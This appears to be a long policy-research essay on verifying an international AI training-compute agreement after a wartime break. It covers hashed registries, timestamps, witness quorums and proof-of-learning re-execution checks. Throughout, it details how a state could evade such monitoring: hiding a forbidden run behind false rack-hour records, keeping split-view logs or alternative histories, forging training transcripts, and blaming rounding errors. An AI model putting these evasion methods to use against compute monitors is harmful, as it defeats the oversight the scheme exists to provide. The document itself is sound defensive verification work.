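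If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would open the one leaf that corresponds to them. If the leaf described a site, the two sides would plan an inspection for later. If the leaf was empty, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. Because the grid assigns each location to one leaf, opening that leaf is enough to show whether a site was declared there. In an ordinary Merkle tree, whose leaves can be in any order, a prover would have to open every leaf to show that an item was absent.

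Such challenges reveal information about both sides. A verifier with unlimited challenges could map the whole country, so an agreement would have to limit their number. Each challenge also reveals to the prover which location the verifier suspects, and perhaps what the verifier's satellites can see.

### Passports for warheads

Perry and Zhukov's protocol tracks individual warheads rather than sites. Each warhead has a "passport", and its owner adds an entry whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead. An entry has eleven fields, including the time, the place, the operation and the staff responsible. Each field becomes a separate leaf with its own random number, so the owner can reveal the location without revealing the names. One field holds the commitment to the warhead's previous entry. Because this link is also sealed, the other state cannot tell which entries belong to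 the same warhead or how many warheads there are.

With each commitment, the state sends a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows the treaty's rules. For example, a warhead must be at a permitted site, and its transport must take a plausible time. When an honest state cannot meet a rule, it flags an exception and explains it. In Perry and Zhukov's example, a Russian train on a route that should take 72 to 80 hours is delayed 24 hours by a blizzard. The proofs cover each step in a warhead's life cycle, but they do not show that the total number of warheads is below a cap.

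At agreed intervals, each state may ask the other to open selected fields. Opening a field can reveal more than its contents. If Russia learns that a warhead was in maintenance in Texas, and also sees the link to the previous entry, it can infer that the warhead was already in Texas at the time of that entry, since maintenance does not move it.

Neither state would have to trust the other's hash function. Perry and Zhukov apply an American and a Russian one to the same data and put the results side by side:

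H(x) = H_US(x) ‖ H_RU(x)

A cheater would have to find two records that match under both functions, so the commitment stays binding as long as one of them is sound. Hiding, however, depends on both functions, because any information that either one leaked about its input would also be in the combined result. Philippe and colleagues recommend a more complex combination that preserves every property that at least one of the functions has.

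The project's team demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Generating the proof for one entry takes about 37 minutes in all, and checking it takes less than 25 milliseconds. At 10,000 entries a day, the rate Perry and Zhukov use to estimate storage, the owner would need about 260 computers running continuously.

### What a leaf could be in an AI agreement

The main choice in adapting these designs to AI is what each leaf describes. The table applies four options to the running example, assuming racks of 50 chips and a break of 18 months. The map covers the whole earth at the resolution used for North Korea.

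| Leaf | Number of leaves | Hashes in a proof | Question that an opening answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point on the map | 233 million | 28 | Did the prover declare a data centre here? |
| A chip | 100,000 | 17 | Did the prover declare the chip with this serial number? |
| A rack-hour | 26 million | 25 | What did the prover declare for this rack at this hour? |
| A training run | 3 | 2 | Did the prover declare this run? |

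The map would work much as it does for North Korea, and the prover would keep locations secret for the same reason, since data centres could be targets in a war. It also addresses the problem of undeclared data centres, but during a break inspectors cannot check an empty leaf until they can visit the place. The prover would have to renew the map regularly, because it could build a data centre after the first commitment.

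Like warhead passports, leaves for chips could record each chip's installation, moves, repairs and destruction. If returning inspectors found chips in an undeclared building, they could ask the prover to open the leaves for those serial numbers.

The closest equivalent of the map grid is a grid of racks and hours. Every rack has a leaf for every hour, so the prover cannot leave out a forbidden run without entering something else in its place. The leaves could have layers too, with an outer message that might give only a label such as "training", "customers" or "off", and an inner message that would identify the run and contain the hashes of its checkpoints and network traffic.

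Inspectors would need to open only a few leaves. If a share p of the leaves is false, a random sample of k leaves includes at least one false leaf with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, as Cankaya and colleagues point out for their traffic hashes. A forbidden 29-day run would occupy about 5 per cent of the rack-hours, so 90 random openings would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of its hours. The prover must commit before it learns which leaves will be sampled. Inspectors also need a way to recognise a false leaf.

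### Asking about a run or a document

Suppose a defector brings out a copy of a model, and the verifier wants to know whether the prover declared the run that produced it. Models and documents have no natural place on a grid, so Meiklejohn and colleagues use a verifiable random function, which uses the prover's secret key to assign each item a single random-looking position in the tree. The prover can prove that the position is correct without revealing the key. It then either opens the leaf there or shows that there is none, which proves that the item is absent without revealing what else is in the tree.

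The lookup finds only exact copies. The prover cannot change physical facts such as coordinates and rack-hours, but it can change a file. If an agreement banned a particular document from training data, the prover could alter one comma, train on the altered version, and then truthfully prove that the original was not in the dataset. Exact matching can also make an honest prover look guilty. If a defector leaks a copy of a model that differs from the declared checkpoint by a single weight, the lookup finds no match. Inspectors would then have to compare the leaked model directly with the declared checkpoints.

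### False and missing records

A commitment prevents the prover from changing a declaration later, but does not guarantee that the declaration is true or complete. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs about a dataset mean little unless someone also confirms that the dataset is the one the developer trained on. Shavit recommends that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs, but concedes that this would not prove they had done no other large runs.

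The prover can no longer fit its story to evidence that emerges later. To hide a 29-day run in the rack-hour tree, it would have to enter about 1.4 million false leaves during the run, before it knew what a satellite, a defector or a forgotten power log would reveal. Inspectors who doubted that a point on the North Korean map was empty could drive there and look. A rack-hour is already past, so they would have to disprove a false entry with other records from the same time or by repeating the declared computation.

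## How can anyone tell that records were not written or altered later?

A commitment binds the prover only once someone else has received it, so inspectors need to know when that happened. Suppose they open the registry for the seventh month of the break and find that the prover declared the cluster as serving customers. If the prover committed to that entry during that month, it had to decide what to declare before knowing what evidence would emerge. A prover that committed shortly before the inspectors returned would have had almost a year to make the entry fit the evidence.

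### Dating a record from both sides

A photograph of someone holding a newspaper must have been taken after that newspaper was printed. If the next day's issue prints the photograph's hash, the photograph must also have existed before that issue. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) generalize this in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. A record must have been made after any unpredictable information it contains became known, and before any public event that depends on its contents, such as the printing of its hash.

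Random numbers work better than headlines, which a prover might guess or influence. A random beacon publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one, which signs and dates each number. But Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, warn that a compromised beacon could let someone predict its future numbers. A prover that knew them could prepare its records in advance. The parties could instead hash together the numbers from several beacons, say one in each bloc and one in a neutral state, so that the prover would have to predict all of them.

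If b_t is the combined number for day t, the chain of daily commitments becomes

C_t = H(C_{t−1}, R_t, b_t)

where R_t is still the root of that day's records. If the beacons publish b_200 at noon on day 200 and a newspaper abroad prints C_200 the next morning, the prover must have computed C_200 in between.

This dates the commitment more precisely than it dates the events in the records. The prover could have written the records for day 200 a year earlier and added b_200 just before committing them. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, therefore treat a timestamp only as evidence against backdating, unless stamping is part of creating the document. Their example is a telephone exchange that needs data from the previous call before it can connect the next one.

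If Choi and colleagues' seed, which sets a training run's initial weights, also depended on the beacon number, no one could have started the run before that number came out. A prover who performed a forbidden run during the break could then not simply reuse the transcript of a lawful run from two years before to account for the chip time, because the old transcript would start from the wrong weights.

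### Linked timestamps, authorities and blockchains

Haber and Stornetta wanted a timestamping service that could not issue false dates even if it tried. When a client submits the hash y_n of a document, the service returns a signed certificate containing

(n, t_n, ID_n, y_n, L_n), where L_n = (t_{n−1}, ID_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1}))

Here n is the request's place in the sequence, t_n is the time and ID_n identifies the client. L_n links the certificate to the previous request. The service also tells each client who made the next request.

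Anyone who doubts the date can ask for the next client's certificate, which must contain y_n, and then continue along the chain. The service cannot backdate a document, because it has already issued the certificates that follow the false date without that document's hash. It cannot postdate one either, because the certificate would need hashes from requests that have not arrived. The service could still cheat only by inventing a chain of clients longer than the doubter is willing to check. A state could do that if all the clients were its own companies, so a treaty's chain should include clients from other countries.

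Printing a hash from the chain in a newspaper makes such a fabrication even harder. The company Surety has used this method since 1995, and its hashes have appeared in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Bayer and colleagues proposed combining many documents in a Merkle tree and printing one root a day. Libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, and a state at war could hardly alter the copies in dozens of foreign libraries.

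Haber and Stornetta's other scheme uses the document's hash to pick k clients at random, who each sign the hash with the date. If a share ε of all clients would sign a false date, a forger has to try about ε^(−k) hashes before finding one that picks only those clients. Even if 90 per cent would do so, a forger who needs 500 signatures has to try about 10^23 hashes. But the scheme needs a large pool of clients, and a treaty might have only a few states willing to act as witnesses.

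A timestamp authority is simpler. It receives a hash, adds the time and signs the result. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, standardised the messages. The client needs no chain and no other clients, but the security of the timestamps depends entirely on the authority's key. Syta and colleagues note that anyone who steals the key can produce timestamps with any past date.

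The prover could also put its hash in a transaction on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin. Each block contains the hash of the one before, and computers in many countries hold copies, so changing an old entry would mean redoing the computation behind every later block and persuading the other participants to accept the result. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and a block's stated time can be wrong by an hour or more, which hardly matters for daily records. However, a blockchain does not stop a state from entering several different versions of the same day's records.

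### Transparency logs

Certificate Transparency is the best-established system for making such duplicates visible. It was developed after hackers broke into DigiNotar in 2011, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Certificate issuers now have to enter their certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for any they did not request. This does not prevent false certificates, but investigators found several issued by Symantec in the logs (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*).

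Each log is a Merkle tree that only grows. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree, using the method from the four-document example. A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains the whole of an older one. Suppose that the log uses the same toy hash and held only the first two documents on Monday, when its root was 51. On Tuesday the operator adds the other two, and the root becomes 57. The operator supplies one extra hash, 72, and a reader who kept Monday's root computes 3 × 51 + 7 × 72 = 657, which gives 57. If the operator had altered either of Monday's documents, the calculation from the old root would no longer give the new one.

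When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to include the certificate, typically within 24 hours. In a treaty, such receipts would protect an honest prover if a log in a third country lost the prover's commitments or deliberately left them out. Someone still has to compare the receipts with the log. Treitz and Künnemann's formal analysis found that plain Certificate Transparency can identify the culprits only if the log is honest. With the addition of a check that Google runs on receipts from volunteers' browsers, it can identify them even if the log is dishonest.

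Software developers use similar logs, some of which now cover AI models. Meiklejohn and colleagues released a tool that signs AI models and records the signatures in the log of Sigstore, an open-source software project.

### Split views

A dishonest operator can keep two trees and show each to different readers. Both trees only grow, so both pass every consistency check. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification from the IETF, the internet's main engineering body, acknowledges that its checks do not catch this and that users must therefore trust each log.

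Readers can expose a split view by comparing the roots they have received. *Fortress* (2026) describes the usual guarantee as eventual detection, and proposes that people who already communicate compare their roots. But a war would cut many of the contacts between the two blocs, and a prover could show one history to its allies and another to everyone else for 18 months.

Witnesses are independent parties that sign the log's root before anyone relies on it. An open specification, *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, sets out their task:

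1. The log sends its new signed root, the number of entries, and a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and confirms that the proof starts from the right place.
3. It checks the proof, which has at most 63 hashes.
4. It stores the new root, then signs it with the current time and returns the signature.

A witness has to store only one root per log. It cannot tell whether the entries are true, so it would sign the root even if every entry were false. But after signing one history, it will not sign a conflicting one, and it can keep the conflicting root as evidence because the root carries the log's signature. Anyone can check the signatures later without a network connection, including inspectors who arrive after a war.

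Syta and colleagues built CoSi, a system that makes it practical for very large groups of witnesses to sign a statement together. Witnesses pass partial signatures up a tree of computers, which combine them into one short signature. More than 8,000 witnesses could sign a statement in about two seconds. The group has to be closed, because otherwise a state could create thousands of fake witnesses. A treaty would therefore have to name the real ones.

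### A quorum from two blocs and neutral states

The standard rule is that 3f + 1 witnesses can tolerate f dishonest ones if every root needs 2f + 1 signatures. Suppose a treaty names ten witnesses, three in each of two blocs and four in neutral states, and requires seven signatures per root. Two conflicting histories would need 14 signatures between them. If the prover controls the three witnesses in its own bloc, they can sign both histories, but the other seven will each sign only one, so the two histories can get at most 13 signatures.

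War then cuts the prover off from the three witnesses in the other bloc. The prover can still collect seven signatures, but only if all four neutral witnesses are working. The table shows what happens under this rule and others, assuming the prover's three witnesses sign whatever it wants.

| Signatures required | Neutral witnesses that can fail before an honest prover is stuck | Neutral witnesses that must cheat for two histories to pass |
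|---|---|---|
| 7 of the 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 of the 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of the 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 of 7 neutral witnesses, with the blocs not counted | 2 | 3 |

Adding neutral witnesses and leaving the blocs out of the count is a better response to cut cables than lowering the threshold. Syta and colleagues suggest something similar, with separate thresholds for each geopolitical region. A threshold of five would let the prover get enough signatures for two conflicting histories. It could send one history to two neutral witnesses and another to the other two, add its own three signatures to each, and open whichever it preferred after the war. This would work even if every neutral witness followed the rules, although they could still discover it by comparing roots.

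The prover might coerce neutral states into signing a second history, or its enemy might press witnesses to withhold signatures so that an honest prover appears to have stopped reporting. Under the last rule in the table, either plan would require coercing three neutral witnesses. CoSi's signatures list the witnesses that did not take part, so inspectors could later check whether a severed cable had cut off the missing ones.

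If every connection fails, a diplomat could still carry a 32-byte hash out of the country on paper, and shortwave radio could bring the beacon numbers in. Because the commitments form a chain, one hash covers every day since the last delivery. But until that hash gets out, the prover can rewrite any records made since then. With daily deliveries, it has a day to do so. If the next hash takes 60 days to get out, the prover could complete a 29-day run and spend another month preparing records to hide it.

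### Witness networks in 2025 and 2026

Today's witness networks are much less diverse than that example. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes the ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device that runs the witness software. Custodians in various places hold 15 of them, but a single team at Google, TrustFabric, operates the network. Google also runs test witnesses on its own cloud, with no guarantee of availability, and is still preparing a production witness.

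The first production policy for Sigsum, a free logging system, included two logs and three witnesses. The witnesses belong to different companies, but Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum* that all three have the same parent company. Sigstore redesigned its log in 2025, and its announcement of the new version, *Rekor v2 GA*, promised witnessing "soon".

The software has had problems too. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes a bug in a Sigstore program that can be set to require confirmation from several logs. The program counted entries instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement by itself. A treaty's software could have the same flaw if it counted seven signatures without checking that they came from seven different witnesses.

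The protocol is unfinished and does not yet specify how monitors, the people who read the entries, will get enough signatures to be sure that they see the same log as everyone else. The basic techniques work, but the parties to a treaty would have to recruit their own witnesses rather than simply join an existing network.

### What a gap proves

Suppose the witnesses received a commitment every day until day 300, and the next one arrived on day 340. The gap proves that no valid commitment reached enough witnesses in between, but it doesn't show why none did.

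A wartime gap is weak evidence of cheating because honest states would have gaps too. Suppose, for illustration, that a gap of this length is 90 per cent likely if the prover is cheating and 60 per cent likely if it is honest. An inspector who initially put the chance of cheating at 20 per cent should raise it to 27 per cent after learning of the gap. In peacetime, an honest prover might have only a 1 per cent chance of such a gap, and the inspector should then raise the estimate from 20 to 96 per cent.

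Inspectors can learn more by looking for the cause. They could check whether satellites saw damage on day 300, whether other traffic on the same cable stopped, and whether the site's power meter kept running. Cankaya raises the same problem for mismatched hashes, which might result from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray. If a cheater can always blame a malfunction, the records deter less cheating, but treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. He recommends testing the system beforehand to find out which false alarms are common.

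Inspectors also need to know whether records are missing or were only committed late. If the prover kept recording and the day 340 commitment covers the whole gap, inspectors can still examine the records, though the prover had 40 days to change the earliest ones. If the recorders were off, inspectors have nothing to examine. Even short outages matter, because an average of 76 minutes a day over 18 months adds up to 29 days, the length of the forbidden run.

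Haber and Stornetta describe a way to detect missing files. A company hashes each document it creates during the day, lists the hashes, and timestamps the list. If someone later destroys a document, its hash remains on the list. A prover that did this with its checkpoints could not deny that a missing checkpoint had existed, though it could still claim that the checkpoint was lost because of the war.

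An unbroken series of commitments proves little by itself. A simple program could send a hash of an empty file every day.

### False records and alternative histories

Timestamps work best against people who do not yet know what they will want to hide. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a company that stamps all its documents as it creates them. By the time it learns which ones are incriminating, it can no longer alter them. A state that plans a forbidden training run, however, knows from the start which records to falsify. It can falsely record that the chips were serving customers and have witnesses sign the entry within seconds, which gives the false record a genuine timestamp.

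A state can also prepare several conflicting registries, just as Anna left a different name with each of several friends. It could deposit one with a timestamp authority, put another on a blockchain, and print the hash of a third in a newspaper. In one version the chips are off in the seventh month, in another they serve customers, and the third includes the run in case a defector reveals it. After the war, the state presents the version that best fits what the inspectors know. Each extra version requires only a 32-byte hash and the effort of inventing the records.

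To prevent this, the treaty has to specify in advance the one place where a valid commitment can appear. It could name one log and allow one entry per site per day. The witnesses' signatures then rule out a second version of the log, and anyone who reads it can spot two entries from the same site on the same day. Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses check software in a similar way, by confirming that each version number refers to only one program.

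The prover could still hide alternative versions of its records inside a single commitment, for example by putting one registry on the left side of the tree and another on the right. Fixing the tree's layout beforehand, as in the grid of racks and hours, prevents this.

### Keeping the evidence valid for decades

Inspectors may want to reopen records many years later, when the cryptography that protects them could be obsolete. SHA-1 was once a standard hash function, but in 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Philippe and colleagues note that experts had expected this for many years.

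That attack produces a pair of matching files, so a cheater has to prepare both before committing. Replacing an arbitrary old record is much harder, because the cheater must find a second file that matches a hash already fixed. But inspectors could not rule out that the prover secretly knew of the weakness when it made the commitment. Haber and Stornetta observe that timestamps are unusually vulnerable to such weaknesses, because a broken hash function casts doubt on every earlier timestamp that relied on it, whereas money transfers made before a function breaks remain valid.

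Combining two hash functions, as in the warhead passports, gives some protection. The other defence is to renew the timestamp with a newer method before the old one fails. The 1991 paper mistakenly proposed stamping only the old certificate again. If someone could find another document with the same old hash, the renewed certificate would fit that document too. Bayer and colleagues corrected this by stamping the document and its certificate together, so that the new hash covers both.

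Renewal therefore requires the original data, so a neutral state that holds only hashes cannot do it alone. The prover would have to hash its archive again. Hashing the 4 petabytes of snapshots from one training run would take about 39 days on a machine like the one that hashed Llama 3.1 405B. Hashing the 1,900 petabytes of network traffic in the storage estimate would take about 600 such machines a month. Inspectors would later check the data against both the old and the new hash, so the prover could not substitute different records during renewal.

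Signatures may fail sooner than hashes, because a large quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, while the known quantum attacks weaken hashes much less. Someone who could forge the signatures of both a log and its witnesses could fabricate an entire history. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the specification for witnesses' signatures, now recommends a signature type called ML-DSA-44 that resists quantum computers. Each signature takes up 2,420 bytes instead of 64, which is trivial for a log that publishes one commitment a day. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page already lists an ML-DSA-44 key for its test witness.

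AI could make it harder to predict when cryptography will become insecure. SHA-1's weaknesses emerged slowly and in public, so its users had years to replace it. A capable AI system might find the next attack much faster, and the states bound by an AI treaty are the most likely to own such a system and keep its discoveries secret. The parties should therefore renew their timestamps on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a warning, and use hash functions with different designs. They should also keep printing the daily hash in newspapers. Haber and Stornetta's links fix the order of records without signatures, so a printed chain would remain useful as evidence even if every signature scheme failed.

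## How can inspectors tell whether the records describe the training that took place?

Suppose the registry in the running example lists four training runs of 3 × 10^25 operations each, all below the limit. Every hash matches, and neutral witnesses signed the commitments on the right days. The transcripts could still be false. The prover could have invented checkpoints for four runs that never took place and used the 35 days of chip time for one forbidden run. Or it could have performed a single run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, cut the record into four pieces, and declared each piece as a separate run.

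Inspectors can expose invented checkpoints by repeating some of the training between them. Repeating the training would not expose the four pieces, because the training in them did happen, so inspectors also have to check where each run began. Choi and colleagues call these two requirements faithfulness and uniqueness. A transcript is faithful if the declared training leads to the declared weights. It is unique if the prover could not have found a different dataset that also leads to the same weights.

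### Repeating part of a run

A transcript divides a run into segments, each of which leads from one checkpoint to the next. To check a segment, the inspectors would:

1. pick it at random, after the prover has committed to the whole transcript
2. have the prover open the checkpoints at both ends, along with the segment's data, code, settings and random seeds
3. hash all of these and compare the hashes with the commitments
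4. load the first checkpoint, including the optimizer's averages, and run the declared training steps
5. compare the resulting weights with the second checkpoint

If the computation is exactly repeatable, comparing two hashes completes the last step. Otherwise the inspectors measure how far apart the two sets of weights are. Choi and colleagues use

error = ‖Ŵ − W₂‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖)

where W₁ and W₂ are the declared checkpoints, Ŵ is the result of the re-run, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The denominator is the average distance that the weights travelled during the segment. An error of 0.01 therefore means that the re-run missed the declared checkpoint by 1 per cent of that distance. The segment passes if the error is below an agreed tolerance.

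How long a check takes depends largely on the length of the segments. With a full snapshot after every thousand five-second steps, as in the storage example, each of the four runs has 150 segments. A rack of 50 chips would need nearly four months to repeat one segment. It could repeat one step in under three hours, so 100 steps would take about 12 days and 300 steps about five weeks. In practice the rack would be slower, because a 4-terabyte snapshot would nearly fill its memory.

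To check a single step, inspectors need the weights from just before it. A prover that hashed every step could recompute those weights from the nearest snapshot in at most 83 minutes. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest that the prover retrain a chosen segment and save checkpoints at closer intervals, with the two sides repeating this until what remains is small enough for the verifier to check.

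### How many segments to check

The sampling formula for the rack-hour tree applies here too. If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, inspectors who sample 100 segments have a 63.4 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment, and those who sample 300 have a 95.1 per cent chance. The length of the run hardly affects these probabilities. According to Cankaya, finding nothing false in 3,000 samples would give 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false.

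Inspectors would detect a wholly invented run with their first sample. Cheating is much harder to find if the prover concentrates it in a few places. Suppose the prover joins the beginning of one genuine run to the end of another. If each segment is a single training step, only one segment in 150,000 is false, and a random sample of 300 has a 0.2 per cent chance of including it. Yet that one step could conceal all the training that the second model had received before the join. Baker and colleagues therefore favour tests that need little computation, so that inspectors can apply them to every segment and then re-run any suspicious ones in addition to the random sample.

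### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first scheme of this kind, mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The prover logs the weights at intervals, along with the settings, the hashes of the data, and a list of the data used at each step. For each pass through the data, the verifier re-runs only the intervals in which the weights changed most. Honest training tends to move the weights gradually, so a forger's shortcuts are likely to be among the largest changes. The scheme also allows "lazy verification", in which the prover at first publishes only hashes of its private data and hands over the data later if asked.

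Jia and colleagues tested how closely an honest run can be repeated. They trained a small image classifier on 50,000 pictures for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. They expressed the gap between the two results as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The gap was about 0.001 when they repeated single steps and about 0.95 when they repeated the whole run. Over the whole run, tiny hardware and software differences had made the two models almost as different as independently trained ones. Inspectors therefore can't check a run by repeating all of it and comparing the final weights, unless they can make the computation exactly repeatable.

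The scheme also checks where a run began. Initial weights are normally random, and a statistical test shows whether each layer of the model fits the declared random distribution. The small classifier stopped passing this test after an average of seven training steps, and a larger one after a single step. The second, third and fourth pieces of the divided run would also fail. If the prover says that a run started from an existing model, it must also supply the transcript of that model and of any earlier models, back to a random start. Inspectors enforcing a compute limit could then add up the operations along the whole chain.

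Researchers later forged transcripts that passed the early schemes' checks. To counter this, newer designs fix the initial weights and the order of the data in advance and check every segment with a test that takes little computation.

### What a checkpoint remembers

Choi and colleagues' cheap test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. They measure this for a document d and a checkpoint W as

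M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

where the loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. A high M means that the model predicts d better than similar documents it has never trained on. In a genuine transcript, M jumps for a segment's documents at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then slowly declines. The verifier only has to run the model on a few documents, which is much cheaper than training. The seed derived from the dataset also determines which documents to hold out, so the prover cannot pick convenient ones.

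Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, using a run of 18 segments. Testing 1 per cent of the documents would take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training. The test exposed checkpoints that did not come from training. When they joined two runs together, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the data declared before it.

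The test also detected segments in which the model had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared data. This matters for compute accounting because a prover that skips a tenth of its declared training frees a tenth of the chip time for something else. The same memory effect appeared in models with up to a billion weights, though frontier models are hundreds of times larger. The effect became clearer as model size increased but was weaker near the end of training.

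The memory test cannot reveal undeclared extra data, because the verifier does not know which documents to try. Re-running the segment can reveal such data, and in the experiment it produced visibly different weights when the undeclared data made up only 5 per cent of a segment and came from a different source. However, a prover that added a modest amount of data to a few segments could escape both tests. This gap is unimportant under a limit on compute, because small additions use few operations, but it would be serious if a treaty banned training on particular data, such as instructions for making weapons.

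A re-run also relies on the declared code. Baker and colleagues warn that a program could load prepared weights while appearing to train, and the inspectors' re-run would reproduce the result. Someone therefore has to confirm that the code performs training, and Baker and colleagues list reliable tests for this as an open research problem. Evidence from outside the transcript, such as hashes from network taps, makes forgery harder because the prover has to make the forged transcript match it.

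### Rounding as an excuse

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 up to 101. AI chips split long sums among many small processors, in ways that vary with the chip model and the software version.

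A prover whose record does not match the re-run can blame the difference on rounding. Inspectors who accept large differences would miss some cheating, but if they accepted only tiny ones, they would accuse honest provers.

One remedy is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that does this and produces bit-for-bit identical results on different Nvidia chips. With it, training a language model with a billion weights took 67 per cent longer on an A100 chip and 374 per cent longer on the smaller T4. At the A100's rate, a nine-day run would take 15 days. So far the library works only on one chip at a time and with 32-bit numbers, whereas frontier training uses thousands of chips and usually numbers with fewer bits.

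A faster approach is to let the chips add numbers in whatever order is quickest and record what determines that order. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this on inference, the running of a finished model. The facts to record are the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work is divided among chips, and the number of requests processed together. When these stayed the same, standard software produced identical results every time for nearly all the models he tested. The exceptions used routines in which processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

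This would help inspectors check the largest part of the registry in the example, the time that the chips supposedly spent serving customers. They could re-run the calculations behind a sample of the recorded answers. To forge calculations that match in every bit, the prover would have to perform them, which would use up the chip time it was trying to hide. Inspectors would also have to check that the prover had not entered the same work twice.

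Cankaya has not tested training, which has extra steps that more often add numbers in no fixed order. He notes that fixed-order alternatives exist, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek already uses them for its V4 models because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. So developers may adopt repeatable training for their own reasons.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, allow for rounding differences and measure how large they get in honest runs. They ran four AI models on four types of Nvidia chip and set a separate tolerance for each operation. For language models, these tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical worst case. Every attack they tried exceeded the tolerances, and no honest result did. With the theoretical limits alone, up to 2.4 per cent of attacks on one language model succeeded. The tests covered only inference. In training, small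 differences build up from step to step, so exact repetition would give inspectors much firmer evidence.

### Repeating the computation years later

Exact repetition depends on software and hardware that may no longer be in use when the inspectors return. In Cankaya's tests, moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. Inspectors who used the current version to check an old but honest record could find a mismatch in every sample. The prover should therefore archive the software itself, including compilers and drivers, because a list of version numbers won't help if those versions are no longer available.

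The original chips may have been scrapped or destroyed in an air raid. Inspectors should be able to use any working chip of the same model instead, since Cankaya got identical results from A100s at two different cloud companies. The parties could store a few racks of each chip model alongside the records.

If no chips survive, inspectors could emulate their arithmetic in software on ordinary processors. Cankaya's emulator reproduces four Nvidia chip models, including the A100 and the H100. In tests on a language model with 4 billion weights, its output matched the chips' output bit for bit. Some of the chips' functions follow no published standard, so Cankaya had to measure them. For one function, he recorded the output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table.

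Such measurements require a working chip, so they have to be made before the last one disappears. Getting them would be even harder if the prover designed its own chips and never sold any, because the verifier would have none to measure. The parties would then have to exchange samples or measurements before a break.

Emulation is also slow. Cankaya assumes a server processor that sustains about 16 trillion operations a second and expects emulation to take at least ten times as many operations as the original. On those figures, one processor would need nearly four years to emulate a single training step of the example's cluster. A thousand processors could check 100 steps in about five months, so a state could afford to check a small sample of steps this way, but only a small sample.

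### Where the checking would happen

To repeat the training, the inspectors' computers need the weights, data and code that the prover most wants to protect, unless zero-knowledge proofs become efficient enough to replace re-execution. Choi and colleagues suggest a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The three-computer site in Cankaya's system overview does not need hardware that both sides trust, and it could be as small as three server racks. The verifier sends in its challenges through a one-way optical link. If the records pass, the only output is a short confirmation, such as the hashes that the verifier asked about, and the prover sees everything that leaves the site.

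The fast chips that repeat the training are too complex for anyone to be sure they haven't been sabotaged. Cankaya therefore has each party connect them to a much simpler computer that it trusts. This computer sends the chips only the inputs, not the prover's declared result, so a sabotaged chip cannot fake a match.

A failed check can leak information, because the verifier's computer could be programmed to send out one bit of secret data by giving a wrong answer. The parties would therefore need to agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

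Cankaya would put such a site inside each monitored data centre, so that secrets never have to leave it. After a war, that data centre may have been destroyed. If it is intact, the prover will have controlled any evaluation computers left there for the whole break, so the verifier should bring new ones. A shared site elsewhere would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to move its most valuable files there, and Cankaya leaves open which procedure states would consider secure enough.

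### Telling a fault from deceit

If the prover cannot produce the data behind a hash, or produces data that do not match it, Cankaya counts the check as failed. If the three computers disagree with one another, the parties look for a fault or sabotage in the site itself. A result is harder to interpret when all three computers agree on it but it differs from the declared one. The prover may have falsified the record, but it may also have noted the wrong software version, or a chip may have made an error during the original training.

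Inspectors could first repeat the step with other software versions and chip settings. Rounding leaves a pattern specific to the hardware and software, so an exact match with a slightly different version would suggest a clerical error in the records.

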